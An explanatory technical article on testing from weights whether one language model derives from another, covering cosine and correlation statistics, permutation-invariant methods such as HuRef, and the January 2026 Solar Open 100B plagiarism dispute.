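# Weight-based tests of whether one AI model derives from another

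## What a lineage test asks and which parts of a model it reads

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Many developers publish this file, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can alter it and publish the result under a new name. A weight-based lineage test compares the weights of two models and is meant to determine whether they came from the same starting point or from separate random ones.

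The test is passive because it relies on traces that ordinary training left in the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls such a trace an intrinsic fingerprint. Its other category is the invasive fingerprint, which a developer plants in a model to detect later.

### Why anyone asks

The largest collection of open-weight models is on Hugging Face, a public hosting site. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 model records there, 1,145,805 of them created in 2025. Uploaders can name a parent model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on the site lacked information about their heritage. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the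 World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reported that under 30% of models specify a parent.

A model trained from scratch has no parent to declare, so a blank field is not always an omission. Horwitz and colleagues' atlas paper also makes a stronger claim, giving the 60% as the share of models with no documentation at all. That is hard to reconcile with *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which found a model card, the site's standard description page, for 67% of 1.86 million models. The narrower claim about parentage is safer, because a model can have a card that doesn't name its parent.

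Parentage matters first of all for licensing. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the licence too. When a model derived from Gemma changes licence, it most often moves to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such requirement. Laufer and colleagues found a change of licence in 15% of 320,065 documented parent-child links, generally towards more permissive terms and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's licence. If the metadata doesn't record a model's parent, readers can't use it to detect such a conflict.

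Questions of lineage also arise in disputes. In 2024 the team behind Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders showed that it was derived without attribution from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In January of that year an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by a customer's employee. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) later tied Miqu's weights to those of Meta's Llama 2 70B. In *modelDNA*, which describes a public lineage scanner, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) complain that such investigations tend to be improvised and depend on someone with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on them.

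A less adversarial motive for testing is to trace a model's descendants. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model after its release, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could use lineage tests to follow altered copies. If a model has a known bias, its descendants are the obvious models to check for the same bias.

Evidence other than the weights is weak. A cryptographic hash of the file changes if even one weight does. A shared architecture is little evidence of derivation, because many unrelated models have the same one. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) classes methods that compare two models' behavior on the same inputs as measures of similarity rather than of weight inheritance, and two models can behave alike without either inheriting the other's weights.

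### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of *d* numbers that represents the token. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the Llama 7B architecture, and each block adds its output to them. At the end, an output matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

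Each block has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions in the text using four matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors, and how well these match determines how much one position draws on another. The value matrix determines what is carried over, and the attention output matrix brings the result back into the main stream.

The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Most recent models use a gated version with three matrices, gate (*G*), up (*U*) and down (*D*), which together compute

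$$f(x) = D\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\big).$$

Here *x* is the incoming vector, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *G* and *U* each have *h* rows, and *D* has *h* columns. Each of the *h* entries in the intermediate vector is a hidden unit. Unit 5, for example, corresponds to row 5 of *G*, row 5 of *U* and column 5 of *D*. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each block.

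Normalization steps come between these parts. Each one rescales the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. Gains are a tiny share of a model's weights, so inspecting them takes little compute. The scanner of Bin Adil and Aamir reads all of them but only samples the large attention and MLP matrices.

The order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping rows 5 and 900 in both *G* and *U*, and the same two columns in *D*, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The order comes from the random starting weights. Fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so a child model mostly keeps its parent's order, as Horwitz and colleagues point out in their atlas paper. Two models with separate random starts are unlikely to share an order. An evader can try to hide a match by shuffling the copied model's units, which does not affect its performance.

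### How one model comes from another

The most common way to derive one model from another is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specialized dataset. Fine-tuning may change all the weights, or it may use a technique that needs fewer computing resources, such as LoRA, which freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. Continued pretraining is the same process on a much larger scale. According to Zhu and colleagues, Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, or 37.5% of the original number. Merging combines the weights of several models, typically by some form of averaging, so the result has more than one parent.

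Those operations usually leave the shapes of the matrices unchanged. Others change them, so a test can no longer compare the matrices entry by entry. Pruning removes layers, attention heads or hidden units. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B this way, shrinking the MLPs from 14,336 units to 8,192. Developers can also add layers to a model. SOLAR 10.7B, for example, is a 32-layer model extended to 48 layers. Another option, often called upcycling, is to expand a model into a mixture of experts, where each block contains several MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts start as copies of the original MLP. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, mention upcycling alongside direct copying among the forms of unattributed reuse that have caused concern.

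Quantization stores the same weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. This adds rounding error but otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs and need not inherit any of its weights. This makes it different from fine-tuning and pruning for a weight-based test, although *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) lists all three as ways of making a child model. But if a developer starts the student off with some of the teacher's layers, the two do share weights. Zhu and colleagues classify DistilGPT2 as dependent on GPT-2, and their test gives the same result.

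### What "independent" means

Zhu and colleagues put the question as a hypothesis test. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two models. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to overturn, is

$$H_0:\ \theta_1 \perp \theta_2,$$

where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Only one thing counts as random in this setup, namely the initialization, the random weights θ⁰ from which training starts. Everything afterwards (the data, the order in which they arrive, the optimizer, even the chance events during training) belongs to a fixed procedure *A* that turns initial weights into final ones. So θ₁ = *A*₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = *A*₂(θ₂⁰), and if the two initializations are independent, the final weights are independent too.

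Two models can be independent even if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the same procedure. Two companies that train the same architecture with the same tokenizer on the same data have independent models if each drew its own random starting weights. The models may well resemble each other, because training produces some structure in the weights of any model. *Training Leaves Traces* warns that this generic structure cannot establish lineage by itself. A test therefore needs a reference set of pairs known to be independent, whose scores show how much resemblance arises without copying.

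The definition also counts a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the student's weights were freshly initialized. The student's weights do depend on the teacher's through the outputs it learned from, but those outputs carry no information about the order in which the teacher's hidden units are stored. A test that checks for agreement in that order will therefore treat the pair like any other independent pair.

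Two training runs from the same initialization count as related because their starting weights are identical. People often say such runs share a seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, but a seed may control several things. In the training setup of *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), it fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data, and only the initial weights matter for lineage. The study also varied the two separately. Its runs with the same initialization and different data orders are related in the sense used here, while its runs with different initializations and the same data order are independent. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that initialization leaves a lasting trace: the seed fixes preferences for particular tokens at initialization, and these remain detectable at any later point.

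Two models are "related" if their weights go back to a common ancestor or a common initialization. "Derived" is a stronger, directional term, meaning that one particular model's weights came from the other's. Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Code Llama 7B are related because both descend from Llama 2 7B, but neither derives from the other. Sibling pairs like this are typical. Among the documented fine-tunes on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues counted about 191,000 pairs of parent and child and about 120 million pairs of siblings.

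An independence test cannot tell these situations apart, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Their test showed only that the weights of Miqu and Llama 2 70B are not independent. The conclusion that Miqu is the descendant relies on other evidence, such as Llama 2 having been public for months when Miqu appeared.

### p-values, error rates and AUROC

Suppose a test gives each pair of models a similarity score between 0 and 1, and someone has run it on fifteen pairs whose history is documented. The numbers here are invented.

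| Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten independent pairs (the reference set) | 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.61 |
| Five related pairs | 0.38, 0.57, 0.72, 0.88, 0.95 |

The test needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly classifies one of the ten independent pairs as related, so its false-positive rate is 10%. It detects four of the five related pairs, so its power is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive, but the test then detects only three of the related pairs, and its power falls to 60%.

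The p-value for a single disputed pair is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the disputed pair scores 0.45 and one of the ten reference pairs scores as high or higher. The usual estimate counts the disputed pair along with the reference set, which gives (1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or about 0.18. Independent models would reach such a score fairly often, so the result is weak evidence. A score of 0.70 is higher than every reference score, but the p-value only drops to 1/11, or about 0.09, the smallest value possible with ten reference pairs. The estimate assumes that the disputed pair, if it is independent, resembles the reference pairs in other respects.

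A p-value is the probability that two independent models would score at least as high as the pair being tested. People often misread a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the two models are independent, but calculating the probability of copying requires further information. If the p-values are valid, someone who calls a pair related only when its p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse at most 1% of independent pairs in the long run.

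The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. The table gives 5 × 10 = 50 such comparisons, and the related pair scores higher in 47 of them, so the AUROC is 47/50 = 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

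AUROC can make a lineage test look more useful in a dispute than it is. Bin Adil and Aamir hold that the worst failure of a lineage tool is a false accusation. On that view only strict thresholds matter, but AUROC also includes performance at lax thresholds that nobody would use to accuse anyone. In the example, the AUROC is 0.94, yet any threshold strict enough to clear all ten independent pairs misses at least two of the five related ones.

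## Comparing weights directly, and the Solar Open 100B dispute

The simplest way to compare two models' weights is to treat each set as a list of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. The matrices must have the same shapes, so that each entry in one list has a counterpart in the other. A list can cover the whole model, a single matrix or only the normalization gains of one layer. The same formula can give very different results depending on which weights the list covers, even when the two models are unrelated.

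### Distance, cosine and correlation

Let *a* and *b* be two vectors of *n* weights. Their Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to *n* dimensions:

$$d(a,b)=\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

For matrices, the same quantity is called the Frobenius distance. It is zero for an exact copy and has no upper limit. It grows with the number of weights and their magnitude, so a distance of 50 could mean that two large models are near-copies or that two small ones are unrelated.

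Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Doubling every weight in *a* changes the distance but not the cosine.

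Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's own average from its entries:

$$r(a,b)=\cos(a-\bar a,\;b-\bar b).$$

It measures whether the entries that are above average in *a* also tend to be above average in *b*.

Cosine and correlation can give nearly opposite results for the same two vectors. For example, *a* = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and *b* = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.987 because both point roughly along (1, 1, 1). Subtracting each vector's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which are exact opposites, so the correlation is −1.

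### Why fine-tuning barely changes the direction

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well. Developers usually train for far fewer steps than in pretraining, and with smaller steps, so the total change δ is short compared with the original weight vector *w*. In a space with billions of dimensions, δ also tends to be almost at right angles to *w*. If the angle is exactly right and δ is a fraction ε as long as *w*, then

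$$\cos(w,\,w+\delta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}\approx 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

Small changes barely lower the cosine because it depends on ε². A change 10% as long as the original vector still leaves a cosine of 0.995.

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this stability to identify a model's base. They joined all the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B into a single vector and compared it with the vectors of ten descendants and four separately trained models with the same architecture. The descendants had cosines between 0.9952 and 0.9991. The lowest belonged to Chinese-Alpaca, whose developers had enlarged the vocabulary, continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of text and then fine-tuned the model on millions of examples. By the formula above, these changes moved the weights by only about 10% of their original length. The separately trained models had cosines of 0.0028 (InternLM),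 0.0083 (Baichuan), 0.0116 (OpenLLaMA) and 0.0151 (LLaMA-2, which Meta trained from scratch).

Almost any threshold would separate these fourteen models. But the descendants had all received little further training compared with pretraining, and the direction of the weights is less stable over longer runs. In the first version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model for 360,000 steps and compared checkpoints 50,000 steps apart. The cosine was 0.56 between steps 10,000 and 60,000, 0.85 over the next interval, and 0.94 over the last. Even that last interval changed the direction of the weights more than any of the ten developers had changed LLaMA-7B's. Zeng and colleagues expect the direction to be more stable in larger models trained for longer. Still, a descendant that branched off from an early checkpoint, or that received hundreds of billions of further tokens,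 could score well below 0.99.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to force the cosine down by repeating the fine-tuning that produced Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B descendant, with an added penalty for similarity to the original weights. Ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5 on eight benchmarks. With the penalty, the average fell to 40.3 at a cosine of 0.97 and to 33.4, roughly the level of guessing, at 0.87. They conclude that a model can hardly keep its base model's abilities without keeping the direction of its weights. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that changing the direction in this way ruins the model. As they point out, reordering the hidden units also changes the direction, without affecting performance.

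Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner estimates the cosine from 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights in each large matrix. The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the scanner samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

A cosine this close to 1 is good evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't reliably show how. Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, scored 0.9998 against its parent, higher than the 4-bit Mistral copy scored against the original. The scanner found the right parent but mislabelled Nous-Hermes as a quantized copy.

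### What unrelated vectors score

The entries of a large weight matrix typically scatter around zero, so if two models are independent, the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. Normalization gains, by contrast, start at 1 and in most models remain largely positive after training, so their products hardly cancel.

The size of the effect is easy to derive. Suppose that the entries of *a* and *b* are independent draws from distributions with the same mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ averages *m*², and the sum over all entries is about *nm*². A squared entry averages *m*² + *s*², which makes each vector about √(*n*(*m*² + *s*²)) long. Dividing the sum by the two lengths gives

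$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{n\,m^2}{n\,(m^2+s^2)}=\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, this is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. The two vectors are alike only in that their entries are positive and fairly uniform. Subtracting the averages removes this similarity, so their expected correlation is zero. The correlation of a particular pair will differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.016 for a vector of 4,096 gains.

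The means need not even be equal. If they differ, the expected cosine becomes

$$\frac{m_a}{\sqrt{m_a^2+s_a^2}}\cdot\frac{m_b}{\sqrt{m_b^2+s_b^2}},$$

which depends only on how large each model's spread is relative to its own mean. Gains averaging 0.35 in one model and 1.0 in another can still produce a cosine of 0.95.

A cosine of 0.96 would therefore be very strong evidence of a relationship if it came from the full weights of two 7B models, but practically no evidence if it came from their gains. An investigator can judge how strong the evidence is only by comparing the cosine with a reference set scored on the same part of the model with the same formula. An accusation made in South Korea in January 2026 did not use a reference set.

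### The accusation and Upstage's answer

The South Korean government was running a competition to develop domestic foundation models, with five teams: Upstage, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. One was to be eliminated after the first evaluation that month. Entrants had to train their models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry looked for evidence such as random initial weights and a complete record of training. Upstage, a startup, presented its 100-billion-parameter entry, Solar Open 100B, on December 30, 2025.

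Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, publicly alleged that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters (the normalization gains) and found 96.8% similarity in certain sections. If he had been right about the derivation, Upstage would have broken the competition's central rule. He also objected that taxpayers were funding the project.

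Upstage replied on January 2 with a public session in Seoul. DigitalToday reported about 70 officials and industry representatives in the room and about 2,000 simultaneous viewers online. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disclosed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves, which plot the model's prediction error during training. The error started high and fell gradually, as expected for a run that began with random weights. A run that began with GLM's weights would normally start with a much lower error. This was the most relevant evidence presented, since it concerned where the training started. A series of checkpoints leading from random weights to the released model would be much harder to fake than logs alone.

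Kim responded to the similarity score by saying that gains have a high cosine similarity in any pair of language models. He compared Ko's method to opening two English dictionaries and remarking that their contents are alike. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage had also recalculated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found no match between the patterns.

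Some of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that the gains make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters and, by DigitalToday's account, took this to show that the other 99.9996% were completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because comparing the gains provides no information about the remaining weights. KoreaTechDesk also misreported the figure, writing that 0.0004% of the parameters "matched" those of the Chinese model, when it is the share of Solar Open's parameters that are gains.

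Kim also rejected a claim that Solar Open had reused another model's tokenizer. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,000 tokens and the other model's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary. Kim said tokenizers from the same family generally overlap by more than 70%. This is reasonable evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but it has limited bearing on the main charge, because a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep the weights of its blocks.

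Ko had already begun to change his position. He deleted the report and wrote in a later post that the token embeddings of the two models had virtually the same distribution, which he now attributed to nearly identical architectures and training code. Asia Business Daily quotes him as maintaining that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without disclosing it. Kim answered that developers of major open models do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it. Upstage did acknowledge that its software for running the model used parts of an openly licensed Hugging Face codebase, and it corrected the licence notice. None of this shows whether one model derives from the other, because independent models can share code.

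Outside experts mostly sided with Upstage on the statistics. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, posted that Solar Open did not derive from GLM. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told KoreaTechDesk that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism. On January 3, Ko Suk-hyun apologized for going public "without more rigorously verifying the basis", DigitalToday reported. The science minister praised the three-day public dispute as a sign that Korean AI could correct itself.

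### How Sionic AI revised its analysis

Ko's company, Sionic AI, then published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, with the comparisons that the original accusation lacked. It added two models with the same vector width of 4,096. The first, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, has no known connection to Solar Open or GLM. The second, INTELLECT-3, is a documented fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, so it shows what the gains of a real derivative look like.

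| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine of gains | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 on average, up to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On raw cosine, the disputed pair scored no higher than Phi did with either model. Since both independent pairs match or beat it, the counting estimate of the p-value is (2 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1, the weakest result possible. Two reference pairs were enough to discredit the score, but they could never have supported the accusation, because the smallest p-value possible with two pairs is 1/3.

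The correlation of 0.01 is smaller than the deviation of 0.016 that chance typically produces with 4,096 gains. Solar Open's gains average roughly 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1.0, so their high cosine also shows that a difference in scale has little effect on the measure.

Comparing only layers at the same depth would miss a layer that had been copied to a different depth, so Sionic AI compared each of 47 Solar Open layers with each of 47 GLM layers. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers at the same depth and 0.940 for layers at different depths. The average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. If Upstage had copied GLM's layers and shifted them by a few positions, one diagonal in the 47-by-47 grid of results would have stood out, but none did.

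The document's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the same-depth cosines average 0.9497 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, but with those values, none of the 47 layers could reach 0.99. One of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The main conclusion still holds, because the raw cosines are high and the correlations are close to zero either way.

If INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the gains during fine-tuning, the gains would have matched GLM's exactly, and the comparison would not have shown how well gains survive training. Sionic AI found that over 90% of the gains had changed in the first three layers, falling to below 10% from layer 13 onwards. The developers had therefore trained the gains, but the changes were tiny, averaging about 0.0005 in the first layer and far less in deep ones.

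The INTELLECT-3 result also weakens the objection that gains are too small a part of a model to matter. Sionic AI compared one gain vector per layer, which is less than 0.0002% of a 100-billion-parameter model (Kim's figure of 0.0004% is consistent with counting both vectors in each layer). Those vectors were enough to identify the real derivative once the analysts used correlation. Ko's mistakes were the choice of score and the lack of reference pairs.

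A correlation near zero does not prove that Solar Open is independent of GLM. Someone who copied a model could have reset the gains and retrained them, or reordered the model's 4,096 internal dimensions in the same way throughout. Sionic AI therefore marks the relationship as "unclear" based on the gains alone and recommends methods that examine more of the model, including HuRef. The revision removed the evidence for copying, and the main evidence for independent training is the records that Upstage disclosed.

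### Baselines for whole matrices

Comparing the large matrices instead of the gains removes most of the problem with averages, but unrelated models can still have a cosine well above zero. *Training Leaves Traces* reports raw weight cosines for two independent pairs: 0.089 for LLaMA-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 for LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B. If their weights were random numbers centred on zero, the cosine of two vectors with seven billion entries would typically be around 0.00001.

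The cause is less obvious here than with gains. A shared mean could produce a cosine of 0.089 by itself only if the average weight were about 0.3 standard deviations from zero, which would be odd for matrices that start out centred on zero. The cause is more likely to be generic structure that training produces. *Training Leaves Traces* found such structure in small GPT-2 models by multiplying pairs of matrices from the same block. For independent models, the cosine between these products averaged 0.027. Subtracting a component that training produces in all such models reduced it to 0.0015. Like subtracting the averages in Pearson correlation, this removes what unrelated models have in common before the rest is compared.

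These baselines make it risky to borrow a threshold from another study. A threshold of 0.05 is more than three times the highest score among the independent models in HuRef (0.0151), yet it would wrongly classify both of the pairs above as related. A threshold of 0.5 would classify both pairs as unrelated by a wide margin and still detect every fine-tune in HuRef, but it could miss a descendant with much heavier training.

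No choice of threshold helps if someone has shuffled the hidden units. *Training Leaves Traces* shuffled those in the MLP layers of four fine-tuned models, from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and compared each model with its parent before and after. The cosine similarity fell by between 0.934 and 0.993. Since it cannot exceed 1, at most 0.066 was left in any case, which is less than the 0.089 between LLaMA-2 and the unrelated OpenLLaMA. To get around this, HuRef compares combinations of matrices that such shuffling does not change. Zhu and colleagues use shuffling to turn a raw distance into a p-value.

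## Statistics unchanged when a model's weights are rearranged

Shuffling a model's hidden units defeats plain cosine similarity because different weights can produce the same outputs. The 14,336 hidden units in one block of Llama 3.1 8B can be arranged in 14,336! orders, a number with more than 53,000 digits, and the model computes the same outputs in every one. Other changes to the weights also leave the outputs unchanged. Several research groups have therefore designed statistics to take the same value for all these equivalent files. However, each statistic is proven to stay the same only under certain changes, and some discard so much information that unrelated models can match.

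### Why many weight settings compute the same function

Consider an MLP simpler than the gated kind, with one input matrix, one output matrix and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x),\qquad W_{in}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{out}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (1, 2), the hidden units take the values (4, 3) and the output is (−5, 15). Swapping the two units means swapping the rows of *W*ᵢₙ and the columns of *W*ₒᵤₜ. The hidden values become (3, 4), but the output is still (−5, 15), and the two versions agree on every other input. The list of eight weights changes from (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −3, 3, 1) to (−1, 2, 2, 1, −3, 1, 1, 3). The products of corresponding entries add up to zero, so the swap lowers the cosine between the two models' weights from 1 to 0. These weights were chosen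 to give exactly 0, but shuffling a large matrix typically brings the cosine close to 0 as well.

Reciprocal rescaling is another harmless change. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights to (4, 2) and halving its outgoing weights to (0.5, 1.5) leaves *f* unchanged, because doubling a positive input to ReLU doubles its output. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, lacks this property, so the same change would alter GPT-2's outputs. In a gated MLP, the output of *U* doesn't pass through a nonlinear function, so scaling a row of *U* up and the matching column of *D* down by the same factor is always harmless.

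Attention heads allow more freedom. The match between positions *i* and *j* is the product of a query and a key:

$$(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j.$$

Only the combined matrix *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K affects the attention score. Multiplying *W*_Q by an invertible matrix *C* and *W*_K by the transposed inverse of *C* leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, since only their product *W*_O*W*_V matters. Many recent models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the position in the text. This rules out most choices of *C* for the query and key matrices, but *C* can still rotate each pair by a further fixed angle.

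A last kind of change affects the whole model at once. The main channel is the vector of *d* numbers that passes from block to block. Reordering its entries is harmless if every matrix that reads from the channel or writes to it changes accordingly. One might expect the same of any rotation *R*, with *Rx* taking the place of *x* throughout, but the normalization steps get in the way. A rotation doesn't alter a vector's length, so the rescaling in RMSNorm, the usual kind of normalization, still works. Applying the gains, however, amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Γ. The rotated model would need *R*Γ*R*ᵀ instead. With gains of 1 and 2 and a rotation by 45 degrees, that is

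$$R\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which mixes the two entries. A gain can only scale one entry at a time, so no choice of gains reproduces this matrix.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that three changes to the main channel pass through RMSNorm: reordering its entries, flipping their signs, and multiplying all of them by a common factor. It also shows that other rotations generally do not. Any rotation would pass through if all the gains were equal, because *R*Γ*R*ᵀ would then equal Γ, but trained gains are practically never equal. The argument applies to a model that keeps its gains as a separate step with unequal values. Some other file could compute the same function without meeting that condition, so an investigator who relies on the argument should first check that the suspect model's gains look ordinary.

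### HuRef's products

The usual way to get a statistic that survives these changes is to multiply matrices together so that the changes cancel. In the two-unit example,

$$W_{out}W_{in}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

both before and after the swap, and the rescaling doesn't affect it either. The product is a sum with one term per hidden unit, the unit's outgoing column times its incoming row. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and a factor of 2 in the row cancels a factor of ½ in the column.

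HuRef, whose plain cosine results came up earlier, also has a version built on such products. Let *E* be a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of a chosen list of tokens. For each block it examines, HuRef computes three invariant terms:

$$E\,W_Q^\top W_K\,E^\top,\qquad E\,W_OW_V\,E^\top,\qquad E\,W_{out}W_{in}\,E^\top.$$

Changes inside the heads and the MLP don't affect the inner products. Including the embeddings also removes the effect of reordering or rotating the main channel, because the same change applies to *E* and cancels. Each term is a table with one row and one column per token, so two models can be compared entry by entry, using cosine similarity, without matching their units. HuRef can also turn the terms into an image and, as Xu and colleagues describe, attach a zero-knowledge proof, which verifies a calculation cryptographically without revealing its inputs. A developer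 could then publish a fingerprint and keep the weights private.

Invariant-term scores fall after long further training. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists a score of 0.995 for Vicuna 7B, an ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, but 0.255 for Code Llama and 0.226 for Llemma, which had hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Both are still above the average of about 0.04 for independent 7B models. In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues found that the signal had vanished in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens and scored only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for independent pairs.

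The token list is another weakness. *SELF* searched for tokens that would make Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5 7B look alike. The similarity of the feature vectors that HuRef derives from its terms rose from 28% to 95%, with no change to either model. An accuser who chooses the tokens after seeing both models could therefore produce a false match. Fixing the list beforehand by a public rule would remove most of the accuser's freedom to do this.

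### Centered residual signatures

*Training Leaves Traces*, published in August 2026, compares products of weight matrices directly, without using tokens. For an MLP, the product is *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ, or *DU* if the MLP is gated. For attention, the products are *W*_O*W*_V and *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. Each is a *d* × *d* matrix that maps the main channel back to itself.

Even independently trained models share a feature of the product *M* if each of their blocks adds its output to its input. Training gives *M* an unusually large component along the identity matrix *I*, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In small networks with this shortcut, the pattern was so strong that the researchers could pair every block's input matrix with its own output matrix from the products alone. In networks without the shortcut, trained to a similar loss, pairing stayed at chance, with 3% of pairs correct. The researchers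 consider it plausible but unproven that the pattern arises because training updates the two matrices in a coordinated way.

A score based only on the strength of this shared component achieved an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing, so the method removes it:

$$R=M-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where tr(*M*), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the two-unit example the trace is 10 and *d* is 2, so the method subtracts 5*I* and keeps

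$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-5\\5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

It then scales *R* to length 1 and computes the cosine between each block of one model and each block of the other, reducing the cosine where the identity component is weak. An assignment algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing of blocks with the highest total, and the lineage score is the average over those pairs.

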